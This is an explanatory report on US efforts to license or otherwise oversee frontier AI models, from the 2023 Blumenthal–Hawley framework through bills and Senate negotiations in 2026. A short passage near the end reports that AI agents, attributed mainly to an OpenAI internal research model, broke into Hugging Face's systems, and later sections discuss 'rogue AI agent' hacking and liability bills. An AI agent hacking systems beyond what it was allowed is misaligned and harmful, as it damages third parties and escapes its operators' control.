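At the rental prices Kapoor and Narayanan quote, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, this comes to between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Even at the higher figure, far too many organisations could afford it for an agency to police them all.

They accepted that a licence limited to the most powerful models might be more practical, but thought it would buy a few years at most. Their own example suggests how many. If costs keep falling at the rate they did for image recognition, a $100 million training run would cost $1 million after about

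7 × log(100) / log(44) ≈ 8.5 years.

If algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, as estimated, this would take about five years, even without cheaper chips. Language models may not follow either trend exactly.

A delay of five to eight years could be valuable if people used it to prepare. For example, Anderljung and colleagues wanted companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would help however cheap AI became. They also expected the most capable models to keep needing vast amounts of compute, so the agency could see new dangers in the largest models before those dangers spread more widely. They thought governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and building defences if millions of people could eventually train such models.

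A company could also train its model abroad, as Dally had warned the senators. Anderljung and colleagues suggested applying the rules to any model offered to people in the United States, since few companies would want to give up American customers. This could work for a company that sells access to a chatbot, but it would do little about a foreign developer that publishes its weights for free. Americans could download the model even if the developer had no office, servers or customers in the country. Only an international agreement could deal with that, and it would need China's support.

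The enforcement objection partly conflicts with the claim that licences protect large companies, because a law that anyone could ignore would not keep competitors out. The two objections could both be right if universities and honest companies obeyed the law while criminals and foreign developers ignored it, which would be the worst outcome for supporters of licensing. Supporters could reduce that risk by ending the licence requirement for a given level of capability once anyone could afford to train such a model. By then the requirement would no longer keep the capability from criminals and would only burden people who followed the law.

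## Why did none of the proposals become law?

Neither proposal to license advanced AI models became a bill in Congress. Blumenthal and Hawley did not turn their framework into legal text, and the Center for AI Policy did not find a sponsor for its draft. A licensing bill would have faced poor odds anyway, because only about one bill in 60 became law in the 118th Congress and it would have needed at least nine Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. President Biden's executive order, lobbying and the developers' change of position may also have hurt its chances, but the evidence for those explanations is weaker.

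### How far each proposal got

Blumenthal had hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023. In May 2025, Green-Lowe wrote that Blumenthal and Hawley "never published any legislation to flesh out that framework". Their closest bill was the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993), which they had introduced three months before the framework and which dealt only with lawsuits.

The evidence that the Center's draft never found a sponsor is indirect but fairly strong. It had none when the group released it in April 2024. A year later, in a public appeal for money, Green-Lowe listed the group's achievements, including 406 meetings with congressional offices and public endorsements of about a dozen bills. He did not mention a sponsor, although one would have been his best argument for funding. He did report that three offices had accepted the Center's edits to their draft bills, for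 example to strengthen a safety office or keep its officials financially independent. He kept the offices' names confidential, so outsiders cannot check this, and none of the three bills passed.

| Proposal | Introduced as a bill? | Furthest point in the 118th Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | No | Subcommittee hearing, September 2023 |
| Center for AI Policy's draft | No | Publication and meetings with staff |
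| AI Insight Forums | No | Roadmap for committees, May 2024 |
| Warren–Graham bill on online platforms (S. 2597) | Yes, July 2023 | Sent to committee |
| Section 230 bill (S. 1993) | Yes, June 2023 | Blocked on the Senate floor, December 2023 |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill (S. 3312) | Yes, November 2023 | Reported by committee, 2024 |

### One bill in sixty

Members of Congress introduced 10,617 bills and joint resolutions in 2023, according to the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024). They introduced another 5,937 in 2024, according to the Congressional Record's *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026). The last law of that Congress was number 274, so the share that became law was

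274 / (10,617 + 5,937) = 274 / 16,554 ≈ 1.7%.

This was a low total. The previous 17 Congresses passed an average of more than 380 bills, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024), which attributed much of the difference to Republicans and Democrats sharing control of Congress and the White House. But even if 380 of the same number of bills had become law, that would have been only 2.3%, so a licensing bill would have been unlikely to pass in an ordinary Congress too.

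The 1.7% figure understates how much legislation became law, because members often attach the text of one bill to another. In *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, Volden and Wiseman (2025) found that hundreds of bills became law inside larger packages. Their examples include Senator Joni Ernst's AI ACCORD Act and Senator Gary Peters's Digital Defense Content Provenance Act, whose names suggest a connection with AI or synthetic media. Peters's text went into the annual defence law. A new agency with power over a whole industry would have been much harder to add to a defence bill without opposition.

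These odds help explain why the three introduced bills failed, but not why nobody introduced a bill to license AI models. Introducing a bill is easy: Senator Marco Rubio introduced 251 in the same Congress, and two became law. Blumenthal and Hawley could have introduced a rough licensing bill to establish a position, as senators often do. Perhaps they could not agree on the details their framework had left open, or perhaps Hawley cared more about lawsuits. The bill he chose to take to the Senate floor that December suggests that he did, but the two senators may also have disagreed on the details.

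### Schumer's decision to leave drafting to committees

As majority leader, Schumer had the most influence over which bills the Senate debated. He held the forums and left the drafting to committees, as he had said from the start he would, rather than asking a small group to write a comprehensive AI bill.

Eight months passed between the first forum and the roadmap, which left fewer than eight months, including a summer recess and an election campaign, before the Congress ended. Green-Lowe complained that Congress had spent much of two years writing two non-binding reports on AI, one in each chamber, and that neither proposed legislation that would do much about the risk of human extinction.

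A faster process might not have produced a licensing requirement. The four senators who ran the forums heard several requests for prior approval but did not recommend it. If they had written a bill in autumn 2023, it would probably have looked more like their roadmap than like the Blumenthal–Hawley framework.

Leaving the work to committees also left open which committee would get a licensing bill. Blumenthal and Hawley led a Judiciary subcommittee, but the Senate sent their Section 230 bill to the Commerce Committee, as ProPublica's *S.1993* records. A licensing bill might well have gone there too, and the committee's most senior Republican, Ted Cruz of Texas, opposed a large government role in AI.

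### Cruz's objection to the Section 230 bill

On 13 December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to take S. 1993 away from the Commerce Committee and pass it immediately by unanimous consent. The bill would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230. Hawley described a user who killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to. He said parents should be able to sue AI companies as they could sue a company that put asbestos in baby powder. He stressed that the bill "doesn't contain regulation" or set any new standards.

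Cruz's objection, recorded in the Congressional Record (2023), was enough to stop the bill. He noted that the committee had not debated the bill, heard testimony on it or held a markup, although it had reported 22 other bills by then. He also feared that the bill would harm an industry in which the United States was far ahead. Investors had put more than $38 billion into American AI start-ups that year, he said, over 14 times the amount invested in Chinese ones.

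Cruz agreed that Section 230 was too broad and that technology companies were harming children. He wanted narrower changes and gave the example of a law against online sex trafficking that had 70 Senate co-sponsors and only two votes against it. He also wanted platforms to lose their protection if they censored users. Hawley reminded him that he had once suggested simply letting people sue technology companies, and asked why AI should be different. Cruz replied that "unleashing trial lawyers" on every company working on AI would not be prudent.

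The bill was a useful test of Republican opinion because it contained the part of the framework that Republicans could most easily support. It created no agency and required nobody to get permission. Since Cruz would not accept lawsuits, he was very unlikely to accept licensing. He called it "dangerous" for government to regulate AI with a very heavy hand, and said that many of the senators who wanted this were Democrats.

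However, the Senate did not vote, so nobody knows how many Republicans agreed with Cruz. His procedural complaint would also have applied to a bill he liked. And two Republicans, Hawley and Graham, had publicly supported licences of some kind.

The opposition also extended beyond Republicans. Two days earlier, a coalition had written to Schumer and Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, that the bill "would threaten freedom of expression, content moderation, and innovation" (R Street Institute, *S. 1993 Coalition Letter December 11 2023*, 2023). The signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defend civil liberties, as well as the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the technology industry group Chamber of Progress (Akin Gump, *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230*, 2023). A licensing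 bill would have raised similar free speech concerns and affected more companies.

The number of votes needed is better evidence of why the proposals failed than Cruz's objection. Democrats and the independents allied with them held 51 of the 100 Senate seats, and ending a filibuster normally takes 60 votes. Even if all 51 had supported licensing, which was far from certain, Blumenthal would have needed nine Republicans. Hawley and Graham would have been two of them, assuming they agreed on a text. The bill would then have had to pass the House, where Republicans held the majority.

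### Did the executive order reduce the pressure to act?

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, between the second and third forums. A senator who was worried about dangerous models but unsure about licensing could reasonably have wanted to wait and see how well the order's reporting requirements worked. The wait could have been long, because the Commerce Department did not propose a detailed reporting rule until September 2024.

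Biden's executive order on AI may have made a new law seem less urgent to some members of Congress. This explanation is plausible, but it is mostly an inference from the timing. Biden said when he signed the order that Congress still needed to act, and Schumer said the same week that the real answer had to be legislation. The committees also kept working on AI bills after he signed it.

The order also became a target for opponents of AI regulation. The Republican Party's platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, 17 days after the 118th Congress ended. Green-Lowe gave this as his reason for focusing on Congress, which very rarely repeals its own laws.

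### What the lobbying figures show

In legally required disclosures, OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. Meta, which had more to lose from limits on open-weight models, spent about $24 million in 2024, though that included lobbying on many subjects other than AI. The research group OpenSecrets counted 458 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024.

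The Center for AI Policy's entire budget was about $1.6 million a year, including rent and events. OpenAI spent slightly more than that on lobbying alone, and Meta's lobbying spending was 15 times the Center's budget. The Center had two lobbyists to cover all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

These figures show that the industry had far more resources, but not that it used them to defeat licensing. On the disclosure forms, companies list the subjects and bills on which they lobbied, but not which side they took or how much they spent on each subject. The framework also had no bill number for lobbyists to list. Some of the spending may have supported regulation, since Microsoft had publicly backed licensing and Anthropic had asked for mandatory tests.

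In the previous Congress, two bills to regulate technology companies had broad support in both parties but never got a vote after the industry spent $37 million lobbying against them, according to the Center for AI Safety. Those bills were close to a vote. Licensing never got that far, so companies had less need to fight it openly. Lobbying could still have discouraged senators from drafting a licensing bill, but proving that would take evidence from their offices.

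### The developers changed their position

Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. On 8 May 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring prior approval would be disastrous. Cruz, who by then chaired the committee, had asked him how harmful a heavy-handed approval process like Europe's would be. The question invited that answer, since few company heads would publicly favour heavy-handed rules. But Altman did not use the opportunity to defend the licence he had once proposed.

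OpenAI's public position had already moved by the summer of 2024. In July it endorsed three Senate bills, which would have given the government's AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis, provided computing resources to researchers and funded AI education. None of them would have required AI developers to get a licence. In August OpenAI opposed California's bill on frontier models, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal officials.

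Anthropic also became more cautious about rules that apply before harm occurs. In July 2023, Amodei wanted models to pass mandatory tests before release. A year later, his company asked California's legislators to amend a bill so that the state would have less power to penalise developers before a catastrophe and would rely more on the threat of liability afterwards. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

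Competition from China and a new administration that disliked regulation are more likely reasons for Altman's change of position than the narrow scope of his original proposal. He had told Hirono that the models of 2023 did not need a licensing agency, so he could argue that he had only ever wanted one for much more powerful systems. But models had improved a great deal by 2025, which should have made his original argument stronger.

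The change cannot explain why no bill appeared in 2023, because Altman and Smith both supported licensing that year and Blumenthal used their support to promote the framework. The change may have mattered more in 2024. By the time the roadmap came out, a senator proposing a licensing bill could no longer count on OpenAI to tell doubtful colleagues that the industry wanted one.

### Bills without licences

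Members of Congress had many other AI bills to support. In May 2023, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch, both Democrats, introduced a bill to create an agency for digital platforms with broad powers to make rules, investigate and impose civil penalties. The Center for AI Safety thought it would probably cover AI companies, but noted that it did not require testing before release. Senators Thune and Klobuchar proposed certification for particular uses of AI. Other bills would have funded research or voluntary standards.

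Milder AI bills probably drew attention away from licensing. A member who wanted to do something about AI could co-sponsor a research bill without upsetting the industry or creating an agency. Green-Lowe wrote that the milder bills already had broad support, and that any binding duty on American AI developers was at the edge of what Congress would consider. When his staff proposed a ban or a pause, they got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended. He found that when they proposed mandatory audits, they were at least invited back.

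But most of the milder bills failed too, so licensing did not simply lose to a more popular alternative. One of them, which the Center had publicly endorsed, would have spent $5 million on helping laboratories that sell synthetic DNA check their customers. Congress did not find time to pass even this relatively uncontroversial bill, so objections to licensing were clearly not the only problem.

### The election and the end of the Congress

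Green-Lowe thought Congress did so little on AI mainly because it was distracted by wars, fights over its own leadership, the budget and the presidential election. The House removed its Republican Speaker in October 2023 and took three weeks to choose another, which stopped most of its business while Schumer was holding his forums.

The distraction of the 2024 election is a less convincing explanation than it seems, at least for the Senate. Volden and Wiseman found that senators running for re-election tend to get more of their bills passed than in other years. Hawley and Cruz were both running in 2024, and both were among the ten most effective Republican senators in that Congress. Hawley was able to advance other bills, but he did not advance the licensing framework.

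The election result removed the last chance of quickly reviving the idea of licensing, though it came too late to explain why nobody had introduced a licensing bill. Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. In December, congressional leaders put together a spending bill of nearly 1,550 pages with a lot of unrelated legislation attached. Small bills often become law as part of such packages, but the leaders dropped this one after Trump and Elon Musk attacked it, and Congress passed a much shorter bill. That Congress ended two weeks later, and the AI bills that had not become law lapsed.

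### The Center for AI Policy runs out of money

The Center started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. Much of this team left soon after the group hired its first professionals that winter. Green-Lowe, who had joined as legislative director, then had to edit the model bill, hire staff and raise money at the same time. The group had five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year and did not reach its full size of ten until January 2025, after the 118th Congress had ended.

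Green-Lowe believed the best opportunity came before his group was ready. He wrote that Congress "panicked" in the spring of 2023 over warnings from people such as Bengio and Altman, but that those who worried about AI safety had neither a concrete policy to offer nor the contacts to promote it. The Center published its full text almost a year after Altman's first hearing. The delay probably reduced the group's influence somewhat. But Hawley and Blumenthal had a short, finished bill on Section 230 by June 2023 and it did not pass, so a finished licensing bill might not have passed either.

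Congressional staff also had very little time for the subject. Green-Lowe estimated that an average staff member could spend 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI, according to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, an essay by a former employee of the Center. The group's 2024 bill had many sections and needed a separate explainer, so a staff member with half an hour could not have read it all, let alone defended it to a senator.

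In 2024 several donors had given the Center six-figure sums after a half-hour video call, but in 2025 its funding fell by more than half. By May the Center had about $150,000 left and was spending about $133,000 a month. Green-Lowe had asked Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, MIRI and several other funders for help without success. He said they made no specific criticisms but told him that other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed a good way to make AI safer, or that they had heard unfavourable opinions of the group.

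The former employee blamed both the Center and its funders. The Center, the employee said, had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that did not suit them, and disagreements over its direction contributed to two founding members leaving early. But funders also set a very high bar for political advocacy, partly because a clumsy campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan issue. By the essay's estimate, less than 3% of the money spent on AI safety went to advocacy. Two people who commented on Green-Lowe's appeal suggested other reasons, though both said they were unsure and neither offered proof. One suspected that press coverage linking safety groups to their rich donors had scared off some donors, and the other that donors with investments in AI companies did not want to slow the industry down.

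The Center for AI Policy closed in mid-2025 for lack of funding, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. In the Center's last normal week, a member of its policy team finished estimating what the model bill would cost the government and industry, according to the Center's *AI Policy Weekly #77*. The former employee knew of no other advocacy group still drafting such a comprehensive bill, and offered to share the Center's internal documents with anyone who wanted to start one.

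## How did later federal bills change the licensing idea?

Later federal bills kept some government check on the most advanced AI models, but most did not include a power to block a release. A bill that Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024 would have let the Commerce Department block a model. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would only require developers to take part in government tests, and the main House bill of 2026 relies mostly on audits and published reports. Senate negotiators returned to the idea of letting the government block models in September 2026, but Congress had enacted none of these bills by the start of December.

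### The Romney group's framework and bill

Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) published a framework in April 2024. They wanted to limit oversight to extreme risks, meaning biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Developers would notify the government before training a frontier model and would need a licence to release it. Licences would be tiered, so a developer might publish the weights of a low-risk model but offer a riskier one only to vetted customers.

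Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, joined the four for the bill (S. 5616), which Sen. Maggie Hassan's office's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes as based on the framework. The tiers and the word "license" had gone, but the government could still refuse. Under the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), the rules would cover a model that met all three of these conditions:

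- Its training took more than 10^26 operations in total.
- It was general-purpose, or its developer designed it for work on biology, chemistry, nuclear or radioactive materials, or cyber capabilities.
- People in the United States could use it.

This threshold was 100 times the 10^24 FLOP in the Center for AI Policy's bill. DeepSeek-R1 would have fallen below it, with about one-thirtieth of the required compute. The bill refers to the total compute used in training, so it would probably have counted reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

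A release would have gone through these steps:

1. The developer tests the model, using an evaluation designed by a new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.
2. It sends the results and a written notice to the under secretary who runs the office.
3. The under secretary may open a review, and has 90 days from accepting the notice to finish it.
4. If the review finds chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security that the developer has not reduced enough, the under secretary may prohibit the release.

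The developer would get an explanation and could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The office could not require tests for anything outside those five risks, so a model that deceived its users or discriminated against job applicants would not fail for that reason.

The evaluation had to measure how much a model increased the danger over a baseline, defined as what a person could do without any covered frontier model. An answer that anyone could find in a library would therefore not count against a model. But because the baseline also excluded covered models already on the market, the tenth model to explain a dangerous technique would look as risky as the first, even if blocking it made nobody safer.

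The bill did not clearly make developers wait for the review. It required notice before release and prohibited releasing a model that the under secretary had already blocked, but it set no minimum time between notice and release. The department could have added a waiting period through regulations. Without one, a developer could have given notice on Monday and published the weights on Tuesday, and a prohibition three months later would have come too late to prevent the release.

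Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years, but a developer that never gave notice would have faced only a fine of up to $1 million a day. The Center for AI Policy's bill had the same weakness.

The bill would also have made owners report any data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a centre that size could perform

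10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days,

of work to reach the threshold for a covered model. One with a quarter of the capacity, running at a realistic 40% of its theoretical speed, would take about four months. Its owner would not have had to report it, so the government could have missed places where developers were training covered models.

The senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed 15 days later when the Congress ended. Romney retired from the Senate at the same time.

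### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill

On 29 September 2025, two years after their framework, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a much narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its purpose. GPT-4, the senators' example in 2023, would be exempt because its estimated training compute was about a fifth of that threshold. Almost any facial recognition system would also be exempt.

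The bill would require the Energy Department, which runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories, to set up a testing programme within 90 days. It would not create a new agency. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data, weights and design details. Nobody could release a covered model, even as open source, without meeting these requirements. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation, whereas $1 million was the maximum in the Romney bill.

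The bill settles some questions the framework left open. It applies to any "person", so it covers universities and individuals. It also covers people who "substantially" modify a model, though it does not define how much modification counts. A developer's duties begin when it takes steps to start a training run.

However, Blumenthal and Hawley's bill would not let the department refuse a release because of the test results, a point their framework had left vague. The department would give the developer a report on the risks and recommend ways to reduce them. A company that had cooperated could release a model even if the model had done terribly in the tests.

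The department might still be able to delay a release. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and does not define sufficient participation by a developer. An official could keep asking for more information, and a developer that released its model anyway would risk the daily fine. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argued that the duty to provide information, backed by a penalty, made the bill a regulatory scheme in practice, and that this scheme was certain to become an active one. That prediction seems too confident, since the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

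The same review noted that the bill provides no new funding, although Blumenthal had warned in 2023 about agencies without money or expertise. The Energy Department has more expertise than a new agency would have had, but it would have to pay for testing the most advanced AI models from its existing budget.

The list of incidents to test for is very broad, including help for terrorists, threats to infrastructure, deception by AI systems and damage to "healthy labor markets". The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system behaving contrary to its instructions, which would literally cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. This definition would be unworkable as a ground for refusing a licence, but it does less harm in a programme meant mainly to collect evidence.

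The bill defers the decision on licensing. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and "licensing requirements". The programme would also develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, including nationalisation. Deferring licensing addresses CSET's complaint that the government should define the harms before licensing anybody. Congress would have to pass a second act to require licences.

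Congress would have to approve any change to the 10^26 threshold too. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution, which normally needs the president's signature. If algorithms kept doubling the value of each operation every nine months, the gain over the programme's seven years would be

2^(84/9) ≈ 650.

By the end of the programme, a developer could match the abilities of a model trained at today's threshold with about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. The computation needed may not keep falling for that long, but a fixed threshold would probably miss many capable models well before then.

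### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, does not require government approval before a model's release. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, developers of frontier models would publish a safety framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. Outside auditors would check whether developers followed the framework and whether their precautions were adequate.

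A developer would also publish a report on each new frontier model before or when it released the model, so the public might not learn about the risks until release day. The developer could remove details to protect trade secrets or security. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

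The draft would require the firms that audit developers, rather than the developers themselves, to get a licence from the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute. This is closer to certification than to the 2023 proposals, because a private auditor would judge the company. The government would control who could be an auditor without deciding which models people could use.

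For three years, the draft would also stop states from regulating how developers train, test and release frontier models, which would override state laws that set their own compute thresholds. States could still apply general laws on consumer protection and product liability. Mollenkamp reported that the override had previously drawn significant opposition to Trahan. The override would be easier to defend if the federal government got strong powers in exchange, but the draft mostly gives it information.

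In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill would require all frontier developers to publish reports on their models. Large developers would also have to tell the government about catastrophic risks, including those from models used only internally (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026). The bill would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general could help enforce it.

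The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power is broader than the Romney bill's in one way, because that bill could stop only a release. But the secretary would have to find that the risk is imminent and catastrophic, which is much harder than finding that a developer's safeguards are inadequate. A model that might help someone build a weapon in two years would probably not qualify.

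The power to regulate models that companies use only internally matters more than it did in 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI attributed this mainly to a research model it used only internally, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). A licence for release would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had not released the model. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill might have given the Energy Department earlier access to the model, but no power to switch it off.

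Some senators wanted to require only disclosure. In September 2026, Coons and Schatz joined two Republicans, Katie Britt of Alabama and James Lankford of Oklahoma, on a transparency bill that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

### The Senate negotiators' draft

Thune, by then the Senate majority leader, was meanwhile negotiating a stronger bill with Cruz and Klobuchar. Cruz's participation was a considerable change, since he had blocked the Section 230 bill in 2023 and warned against heavy regulation. He described the new bill's purpose narrowly, as dealing with catastrophic biological and nuclear threats.

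The negotiators had not published a text, so the details come from anonymous aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported on 11 September that the bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities. It would have three main parts:

- **Duty of care:** developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
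- **Power to block:** the government could stop the release of certain models it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.
- **Override of state laws:** states could not enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to send government auditors to test a developer's products and demand proof that it was taking reasonable precautions. Reuters could not find out which precautions would count as "reasonable".

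The power to block could work in two ways. If the secretary could issue an order that took effect immediately, the developer would have to keep its model off the market while it sued, which would be close to licensing with a right of appeal. If the government first had to persuade a judge, the developer could release the model unless the government won in time. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

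Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The power to block a model would be much less effective if the government had to rely on the developer's own test results.

The duty of care would affect developers even if nobody blocked a model, because a company that skipped a sensible test could be breaking the law. Courts or officials would still have to decide what counted as careful practice, a difficulty the Center for AI Policy had raised in 2023. The negotiators limited their version to catastrophic risks. A separate draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*.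 That duty could extend to complaints far more ordinary than catastrophes.

The talks had stalled by 29 September. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz and Klobuchar said the Commerce Committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said that without an agreement between the parties, any markup would have to wait for the weeks between the election and the new Congress. President Trump was another obstacle, because he had said on 14 September that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI.

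### Hawley's turn to liability

Hawley and Blumenthal used the same moment to seek a vote on their testing bill. In a mid-September letter to congressional leaders, they wrote that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any remaining doubt about the danger, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before the election (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

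Two weeks later, Hawley was concentrating on a different solution. At a hearing on 30 September, he argued that AI agents were products and that people who made them recklessly should pay for the damage. He announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the next day with Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two kinds of liability under the federal law against hacking:

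- **Operators** would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss through hacking.
- **Developers** would be liable, in criminal as well as civil cases, if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop an operator or developer that committed or attempted a hacking offence. The bill has no compute threshold, so it would apply to a small agent that a licensing law would not cover. It would not apply to a model that explained how to make a virus, since that is not hacking.

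*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) described Hawley as pushing for strict liability. Hawley's bill is milder, because a prosecutor or victim would have to show recklessness or a failure to take reasonable precautions. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, did recommend strict liability at the hearing. He also warned that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human criminals. Hawley's developer rule partly avoids this problem because it depends on what the company knew instead of what the agent intended.

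Hawley's proposal returned to his 2023 emphasis on liability. It departed only from the testing bill he had been promoting two weeks earlier, which he did not withdraw. At the same hearing, Blumenthal urged senators to support the testing bill, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Blumenthal still wanted the government to examine models before they did any harm, while Hawley expected the threat of liability to make companies examine them.

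Hawley also distrusted the industry's calls for regulation. Several heads of AI companies had warned of existential danger and asked for rules. He said their plans would exempt them from competition law, let them cooperate and give them a role in writing the regulations. "No to them writing the regulations," he said, according to MeriTalk. He would not say whether he thought AI threatened humanity, but he objected to companies claiming that their products might be out of control while avoiding responsibility for the results.

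Hawley had raised the same fear of regulatory capture in May 2023 against the agency Altman proposed. It is a reasonable objection to letting developers set their own standards, but their help would still be needed. A judge deciding whether a safeguard was "reasonable" would probably look at what other AI companies did, so the industry could influence the standard in Hawley's bill without helping to draft it.

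Most Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China. The White House preferred voluntary promises. The day before the hearing, Trump had met industry executives who signed safety commitments he called "morally binding". Blumenthal replied that companies could decide to stop being morally bound.

### Which of these bills are licensing?

The bills differ in whether the government could refuse an honest developer. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, tests it honestly and finds that it would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The company reports this to the government but wants to release the model anyway. The bills would have different results:

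| Bill or draft | Could the government refuse? | Who would decide | Main penalty | Status on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616), 2024 | Yes | Under secretary at the Commerce Department | Up to 10 years in prison for defying a prohibition | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), 2025 | No, if the company had taken part in testing | The company | At least $1 million a day | Introduced, no vote |
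| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | No | The company | Up to $1 million a day | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 | Only if the catastrophic risk was imminent | Secretary of Commerce | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Introduced, under revision |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Probably | Undecided, with a role for federal courts | Undecided | No agreement or published text |
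| AI Agent Accountability Act, October 2026 | No | The company | Criminal and civil liability for hacking | Announced, not passed |

The Romney group's bill amounts to licensing, even though a company could release a model if the under secretary did nothing. A company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would be unlikely to release it without some sign that the office would not object. The negotiators' draft would also be licensing if the government could block a model without first going to court. Otherwise, it would be closer to ordinary law enforcement.

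Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill falls between licensing and disclosure. Companies would have to cooperate with testing to release a model, which is more than registration, but a dangerous result would not block the release. The two House proposals would mainly require disclosure and audits. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is an important addition, but the government would use it only in exceptional cases, and most models would be released without any official deciding that they were safe enough.

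None of the six bills would require approval before training, which Tegmark, Bengio and the Center for AI Policy had wanted. The bills also drop the idea of licensing AI for particular uses, such as facial recognition.

### After the November election

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. If Senate Democrats all voted together, they would need only four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, compared with nine in 2023. But Trump will still be president, and overriding a veto with every member voting takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

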